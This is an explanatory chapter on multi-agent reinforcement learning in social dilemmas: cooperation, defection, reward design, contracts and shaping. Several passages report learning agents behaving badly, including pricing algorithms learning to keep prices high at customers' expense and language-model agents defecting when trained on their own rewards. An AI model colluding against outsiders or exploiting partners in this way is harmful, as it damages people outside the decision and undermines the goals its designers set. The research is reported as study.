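Cooperating is a single move in a payoff table, but in a larger environment cooperating or defecting may take many steps, and an agent has to learn how to do either. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this with two small video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Each agent trained its own neural network by Q-learning on its own reward and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

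In Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Either can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting someone earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often where apples were plentiful and removal was brief.

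In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing this bonus or the distance led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check whether these games were dilemmas, the researchers matched policies trained under the peaceful and aggressive conditions against each other and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. They counted the table as a social dilemma if agents had a motive to defect even though mutual cooperation gave a higher return than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. The motive could be greed (exploiting a cooperator gives a higher return than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector gives a higher return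 than being exploited). Most dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, which have both motives. Wolfpack also produced games of chicken, which have only greed, and stag hunts, which have only fear.

Agents in games with the same kind of payoff table could still respond differently to the same change. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to extra capacity helping agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In their account, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

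Patience also had a different effect than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. This makes sense in Gathering, because firing takes time now and brings extra apples later, whereas defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma raises reward immediately and lowers it later. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 therefore do not apply to every dilemma with the same payoff table.

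### Language models in dilemmas

The networks of 2017 were tiny and began with no knowledge. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness and reciprocity, which might make them less likely to learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent form of GRPO, in which each agent maximised its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All the models cooperated some of the time before training, and training removed this cooperation.

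In Trust-and-Split, another of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims exceed ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50. Agents trained on their own rewards told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins, so they averaged exactly 27.5.

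Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. These agents averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against selfish agents, which got 50.6. A version of opponent shaping, the approach behind LOLA, produced agents that cooperated somewhat less with each other but were much harder to exploit. They averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against selfish agents, which got 30.0. However, two of the eight training runs with this method ended in greedy play.

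The small networks of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate while maximising their own returns, but they also trained against simple fixed players. Piche and colleagues trained agents against copies of themselves. Without the shaping term, these agents defected even when they also trained against their own past versions, perhaps because those versions were too similar for an agent to benefit from adapting to each one.

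Models can also defect without any such training. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on four dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. They tested one model both with and without reasoning. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 when they played each dilemma once. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated often.

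When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, the average rose to 0.59. When partners changed every round but could see each other's records, it was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when the records also covered what earlier partners had done. Binding contracts, which change the payoffs, raised it to 0.80. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, contracts and the fuller records, so the differences among these three come from how the models play.

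They then simulated a population in which models with higher individual payoffs became more common. With the same set of models, this selection lowered the average to 0.02 in single plays and raised it to 0.99 in repeated play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under repetition hardly depended on whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. Theory predicts this, because with the rewards used (2, 1, 3 and 0) the thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both 50%, below all three settings. A test at 40% would have been more informative. Rivalry between groups can also affect cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that two of three small models needed both this rivalry and repeated meetings to keep cooperating.

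### Rescaled rewards and lost cooperation

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves all preferences, best responses and equilibria unchanged. It also leaves the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) unchanged, because the factor cancels. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to separate the effects of the game from those of the learning process. The researchers started with agents that already cooperated, multiplied the training rewards by a factor between 0.25 and 4, and checked whether further training destroyed the cooperation. They always tested the agents with the original rewards.

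In one of their two games, each agent is better at producing one of two goods and needs both. To cooperate, each agent specialises and gives away half of its output. In one version, this makes each agent 84% better off than self-sufficiency does. The researchers compared three kinds of learner. In the first, the policy and the value estimate share layers of a neural network, as they often do in actor–critic methods. The second has the same network, but errors in the value estimate cannot alter the shared layers. The third learns no value estimate. The table shows how many of 60 runs lost cooperation, defined as failing five tests in a row.

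| Rewards multiplied by | Shared layers | Shared layers protected from value errors | No value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Larger rewards produce larger targets for the value estimate, which lead to larger updates to the layers it shares with the policy. Those updates can make an agent stop cooperating even though it has no more reason to defect than before.

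The second game is a small grid in which apples stop growing unless agents spend some of their picking time cleaning a river. Learners with unprotected shared layers kept cooperating in all runs up to a factor of 2 but lost cooperation in 11 of 20 runs at a factor of 4. The other two kinds of learner never lost it. These results depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network. When Hao and colleagues swapped the two games' optimisers, cooperation survived in every run of the trading game, but all three kinds of learner failed in the river game at a factor of 4.

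The experiments cover two small games and start from cooperation the researchers had already verified, so they do not show how often this happens elsewhere. They do establish that two reward functions that are equivalent under the axioms can lead to different joint behaviour.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

For two competing shops, cooperation means keeping prices high. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but if both do, both earn less and their customers benefit. Agreeing to keep prices high is normally illegal, but the law is harder to apply to algorithms that learn to keep them high without communicating.

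Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, remembered only the last price set by each firm, and received its own firm's profit as reward, with a discount factor of 0.95. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.9. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the algorithms settled between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the main setting, about half of 1,000 sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and most of the others came close.

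To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the firm that made it, typically by 3% to 4%. The algorithms never learned grim trigger, a policy that punishes a single price cut forever. They experimented at random while learning, so such a policy would soon have trapped both in a price war.

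Memory and patience affected profits largely as the folk theorem suggests. Without memory, profits stayed close to the competitive level, and reducing the discount factor to 0.35 lowered the score from over 0.8 to 0.16. The score was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Learning was slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of periods.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, list later studies that found collusion with more advanced algorithms, with less information about rivals and in other kinds of market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports algorithms that learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, although only in some runs.

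The main dispute is whether the algorithms keep prices high because they have learned to punish undercutting or because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Economists call the first genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices for the second reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), simulations with enough exploration showed no collusion, and collusion broke down when researchers moved trained algorithms to a different market.

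*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that the supposed punishment may be just a return to the usual price after a disturbance. But Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before raising them again, which a simple return would not explain. However, Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which algorithms also punished price increases, which fits badly with the idea that they learn to punish in order to deter undercutting.

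Whether pricing algorithms collude also depends on when they can change prices. Most simulations let the firms change prices simultaneously or in strict turns, while Conjeaud and colleagues let each change at random moments. With random timing, algorithms without memory stopped colluding. Under simultaneous updates, they drift back to high prices together because their estimates of the value of low prices fall at the same time. When only one raises its price, its rival's price is still low. Algorithms that observed the rival's current price still colluded, but those that observed only its average price since their own last update mostly did not.

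Algorithms can learn genuine collusion in simulations, but whether they do depends on what they can observe and which agents they trained with. Evidence from real markets is thinner. Profit margins at German petrol stations rose gradually after algorithmic pricing spread, which would fit algorithms slowly learning to collude. However, there is little sign that firms use Q-learning in particular.

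### Do dilemmas refute the reward hypothesis?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that social dilemmas are not evidence against it. Each prisoner's reward expresses that prisoner's goal, and each pursues it successfully given what the other does. Neither was given the goal of making the pair better off, so it is no surprise that they don't achieve it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a game is only a dilemma if each agent's utility already includes everything the agent cares about. If one prisoner cared about the other's sentence, the numbers in the table would be different. Calling a game a dilemma therefore assumes that numbers can represent the agents' goals.

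The group's goal can also be a scalar. If a designer wants the highest total reward, mutual cooperation scores 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so a controller that maximised this total would cooperate. Piche and colleagues gave agents such a reward, and the agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other.

Critics answer that specifying goals separately for each agent leaves out what the designer cares about. Ng and colleagues describe the general problem as one of externalities, in which an agent that maximises its own utility ignores the harm it does to others unless something makes that harm reduce its own utility. The people harmed may not even take part in the decision. In the pricing simulations, neither firm's reward includes the customers' losses. Adding the two rewards together would not help, because their sum is highest at the monopoly price.

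Social dilemmas don't refute the reward hypothesis as Sutton and Barto state it. They claim that a goal can be expressed as a reward, and every goal in a social dilemma can be. A counterexample would have to be a preference over joint outcomes that no scalar could represent, and such a preference would violate the same axioms if a single agent held it.

The critics are right to reject a different claim, which designers can easily come to assume, that the design is finished once every agent has a suitable reward. The designer also has a goal for the agents jointly, a ranking of their joint outcomes, which the separate rewards do not contain. Those rewards do not even determine whether mutual cooperation is better than one agent's gain at the other's expense, since that depends on how much each agent's reward should count. The designer can express this goal as a number, but a designer who controls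 only some of the agents cannot make the others maximise it. The agents that do maximise it may end up with 17.5 against 50.6, like those in Trust-and-Split.

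## Changing the rewards to change the joint outcome

With one agent, a designer can write a reward for the desired behaviour and let the agent learn it. With several, changing one agent's reward can also change which actions are best for the others. In the earlier game of chicken, the drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one drives on, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a designer wants both to swerve but controls only the first driver's reward, and subtracts 3 whenever that driver drives on. Swerving is then the first driver's best action whatever the second does, so the second does best by driving on, which leaves the first with 2. Changing one driver's reward has created a new game, and the designer has to work out how both drivers will play it.

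The table shows four ways of changing the rewards in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, starting from the rewards used earlier. Each row gives one agent's reward after the change, and the last column lists the Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises.

| Change | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Both defect |
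| Each agent passes half its reward to the other | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Each agent loses 0.5 for every unit it is ahead | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| A lone defector pays the other 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Potential-based shaping | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Both defect |

### Sharing rewards

If each agent passes a fraction *s* of its reward to the other, a lone defector keeps 5(1 − *s*) and a lone cooperator receives 5*s*. Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *s*), so *s* must be at least 0.4. Against a defector, it is at least as good when 5*s* ≥ 1, so *s* must be at least 0.2. Once *s* reaches 0.4, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is a best response to anything the other agent does. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the game is chicken.

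*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures a dilemma's severity by the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation stays dominant. In this game the share is 0.6. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, it is 0.75. If each of *n* agents keeps only 1/*n* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, they all receive the group's average, which is a common reward. Enough sharing therefore always makes cooperation dominant in the dilemmas the paper considers, where each act of cooperation raises the group's total, but large groups may have to share almost everything.

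Agents can sometimes keep more of their own reward by choosing which agents to share the rest with. Willis and colleagues compare two games with three agents, in which an agent earns 1 by defecting and gives the others a total of 3 by cooperating. In one game, the other two agents benefit equally, and each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. In the other, the whole benefit goes to the next agent in a circle. Sharing equally would again limit each agent to 3/5, but each can keep 3/4 if it shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it.

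Sharing requires a currency that all the agents value equally, so the result depends on the scale of the rewards, as it did when a designer added them up. If we triple the second agent's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 6 by defecting against a cooperator, while the first agent loses only 3. The fraction of their rewards that both must share then rises from 0.4 to 2/3.

### Disliking inequality

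The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes. For two agents, their formula is

U₁ = r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Researchers often call these envy and guilt.

A lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 more than the other agent, so defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β. At β = 0.4 this equals 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any β, because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would get 0 or less instead of 1. With two equilibria, the agents have a coordination problem. At β = 0.5 and with no envy (α = 0), an agent should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. If α is 1, the lone cooperator's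 reward falls to −5, and the required probability rises to about 92%.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested the formula on groups of five actor–critic learners in two grid games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and an area the agents strip bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste. An apple gives a reward of 1 in both games, and an agent can give up 1 to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, each agent compared running totals in which older rewards counted for progressively less.

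Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better, and two of the five regularly cleared waste. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that took too many. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. These would not solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator would still be worth 4.75. Much of the benefit in the grid games came from timing. Picking the last apples brings reward at once and causes harm much later, so an agent has trouble connecting the harm to the picking. Guilt or a fine arrives soon after the act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

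They also concluded that no single number could adequately describe how a group with mixed interests was doing, and reported total reward, equality and sustainability separately. A designer choosing between two groups would still have to weigh these measures against each other.

### Rewarding influence

Guilt and envy require agents to see each other's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for affecting what others do. The influence of agent *k* on agent *j* is

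D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ]

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ) gives the probabilities of *j*'s next action given what *k* actually did, and p(aⱼ) is their average over everything *k* might have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. If *j* normally turns left half the time but does so 90% of the time after *k*'s move, *k*'s influence is 0.37. In training, *k*'s reward is a weighted sum of its influence and its ordinary reward. In a single prisoner's dilemma the agents move simultaneously, so neither can influence the other and the method changes nothing.

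Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest, with five training runs per method. Groups with influence-seeking agents earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners. They also earned more than groups in which agents could see each other's actions but received no reward for influence, so the extra information does not explain the whole gain. In one Cleanup group, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements that apples had grown outside their view.

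An agent can also influence others by getting in their way, and Jaques and colleagues warn that rewarding influence may not always produce cooperation. In a second experiment, they rewarded influence through messages. They argue that this is safer because listeners learn only from their ordinary rewards and can ignore messages that do not help them. However, a listener may keep following messages that are useful on average but sometimes mislead it.

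### Binding contracts

Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract that makes a lone defector transfer *x* of its reward to the other agent. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − *x*, and cooperating with a defector yields *x*. Cooperation is dominant if 5 − *x* is at most 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, and *x* is at least 1, the reward for mutual defection. The smallest transfer that meets both conditions is 2, and any larger transfer makes cooperation strictly better whatever the other agent does.

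A payment of 2 for defecting produces the same payoff table as sharing 40% of all rewards. However, the payment contract needs a definition of defection and a way to detect it, which can be hard in a game with thousands of steps, while sharing needs only a record of each agent's rewards.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) adds a stage to a Markov game in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If the agents can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards) maximises the total reward. Voluntary gifts do not have this effect, because once an agent has cooperated, giving it the promised reward only lowers the giver's own reward.

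Contracts raised the total reward in the experiments, which covered five games with two, four or eight learning agents and five runs per setting. However, the agents had difficulty exploring contracts and actions together. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) reduces this problem with a training method borrowed from multi-objective learning, and tests the method in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

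A contract that maximises the total may divide it very unequally. Without an agreement, both prisoners defect and get 1. The proposer can offer a contract in which both cooperate, any defector pays a heavy fine, and the other agent hands over 2 of its reward. The proposer then gets 5 and the other agent gets 1, as much as it would get by rejecting the offer. If several agents can make proposals, the highest total may also no longer be guaranteed. In a simulated dilemma in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), an outside party learned to offer all agents the same simple contract, which evened out their results without lowering overall performance.

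### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Sometimes a designer wants agents to learn faster without changing the game. Potential-based shaping does this by assigning each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The extra rewards over a whole run are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent's return changes by the same amount whatever it does. Without discounting, for example, an agent that rides a bicycle in a circle pays back on the second half everything it gained on the first.

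Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that this kind of shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts all of an agent's returns from a given starting state by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. In a single prisoner's dilemma, shaping subtracts the same number from all four cells of the table, so it can never remove the dilemma.

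Potential-based shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that it is equivalent to starting a Q-learner with the potentials as its initial value estimates. These estimates affect only the learning speed of a single agent that always finds the optimal policy eventually, but they can lead several agents to a different equilibrium.

Their experiment used a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned the outcome worth 10 in 72 of 100 runs. When the potentials were higher along the path to that outcome, they learned it in all 100 runs. When the potentials instead favoured mismatched actions, they learned it in none of the 100 runs. They settled on the safe branch, which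 is also an equilibrium, rather than learning to mismatch.

A fourth group received ordinary bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. Mismatching then brought 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, against 20 for matching and 9 for the safe branch, and the agents learned to mismatch. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there may be some game whose equilibria it changes.

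A designer who knows more about the game can use a looser condition. *ARMS* (2026) automates shaping for several agents and proves that, in a deterministic environment, equilibria stay the same if the new rewards rank outcomes in the same order as the old ones. Keeping the same order does not guarantee the same equilibria when agents randomise. Raising the reward for driving on alone in chicken from 7 to 10 leaves the order unchanged, but each driver's probability of swerving in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

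### Whether agents would accept the change

A company that trains all the agents can give them any rewards it likes. Agents with different owners are harder to change, since each owner has to agree. Willis and colleagues object that it may be irrational for a self-interested agent to adopt guilt or similar additions to its reward. For example, an agent that values the other's reward as much as its own would rather cooperate with a defector (worth 2.5 to it) than defect too (worth 1). A partner with unaltered rewards will then defect and get 5 each time, while the altered agent's owner gets 0. The guilty agents in Cleanup had the same weakness, and Hughes and colleagues found that these agents succeeded only when they made up most of the group.

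Transfers of actual reward are easier to accept, because an agent gets something in return. If both prisoners share 40% and cooperate, each ends up with 3 instead of 1. But each would prefer to be the only one that shares. Suppose only the first agent commits to sharing, and passes on slightly more than a quarter of its reward. It still does best by defecting. The second agent gets about 1.25 whether it cooperates or defects, but slightly more if it cooperates. If it does, the first agent keeps about 3.75, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, while the total falls from 6 to 5.

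The person who sets the payments may also not know what the agents want. Ng and colleagues compare two traditional remedies for harm to others. A tax on the harm requires an authority that knows how much the harm costs and can collect the money. With tradable permits, the authority sets only the total harm allowed, and the agents' trades determine the price. In theory, if trading costs nothing, the permits end up with the agents that gain most from using them.

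Another approach is to ask the agents how much they value each option and make lying unprofitable. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the option with the highest total reported value wins, and each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose that option X is worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and option Y is worth 2 to each. If both tell the truth, X wins by 5 to 4. Without the first agent, the second would have chosen Y and got 2 instead of 1, so the first pays 1. The second pays nothing and keeps its 1. If the second agent had claimed that Y was worth 4 to it, Y would have won by 6 to 5, but the second agent would have paid 2 for the first agent's loss, leaving it with 2 − 2 = 0. An agent's value minus its payment equals the group's total value minus the best total the others could have had without it, which resembles a difference reward.

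Learning agents may not know their own values well enough to report them. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a principal, such as an insurer, that pays a learning agent for choosing certain actions in an MDP. The principal does not know the agent's rewards, so it first looks for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action. This payment equals the agent's highest Q-value minus its Q-value for the desired action.

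For a prisoner who faces a cooperator, this difference is 5 − 3 = 2. The principal could find it by halving the range with each offer for cooperation. The prisoner would accept 2.5 and refuse 1.25, so the next offer would be 1.88. Once the principal knows the payments, it learns which actions are worth paying for. Helou proves that the average loss of total reward, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks to zero over time.

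The proof assumes that every state comes up often enough and that the agent learns to respond well to whatever payments the principal offers. The second assumption excludes a shrewder agent that might refuse 2.5 at first to get a better offer later. Helou's simulation is also much simpler than the mechanism. A single Q-learning agent can move fast and pollute, move slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that cleans up pollution. Without payments, it mostly chose the fast option and pollution built up. A fixed subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised the total reward of agent and principal. But Helou set the subsidy to offset the agent's cost, so the simulation shows only that payments can work when the principal already knows that cost. It does not test the mechanism's search for it.

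### Objectives written in words

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designers of multi-agent systems should stop writing numerical rewards and describe their goals to a language model instead. A sentence like "work together efficiently without collisions" is easier to write and check than a formula with a dozen weights, and the designer can reuse it for a different number of robots. Their best evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards led to better results than human experts' rewards on 83% of them.

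Most of that evidence comes from single agents. Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their thesis, several of them with many agents, but have not run them. They acknowledge that a model may misunderstand an ambiguous instruction or write an unsafe reward, and that frequent changes to the reward could disrupt learning.

They describe two ways to use language. In one, the model writes a reward function and the agents then train on it with standard methods. The agents therefore still learn from a scalar, and the language model has only replaced the person who wrote the reward function. DeepSeek-R1, their example from language model training, also received a number as its reward for a correct answer. *MARS-RA* (2026) converts comparisons of agents' behaviour into contribution scores, uses the scores as potentials, and adds the resulting scalar to the environment's reward. *Vision-Based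 Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also converts judgements into potential-based rewards. Because both methods use potentials, they can help agents reach a good equilibrium but cannot create one.

In the other approach, language models control the agents directly and coordinate by exchanging messages. They need no reward while they act, although developers usually trained them with scalar rewards beforehand. If the agents continue to learn by reinforcement learning, somebody again has to turn their results into numbers.

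Today's models write much better code than GPT-4 did, so they may well take over most of the work of writing rewards. But when they choose rewards for several agents, they would still be choosing the game those agents play. A model asked to make two prisoners cooperate might add a bonus of 1 for cooperating. A prisoner would then earn 4 by cooperating with a cooperator, but would still earn 5 by defecting. The bonus has to be at least 2, and to find that number the model needs to compare the agents' rewards for every combination of actions, as a human designer would.
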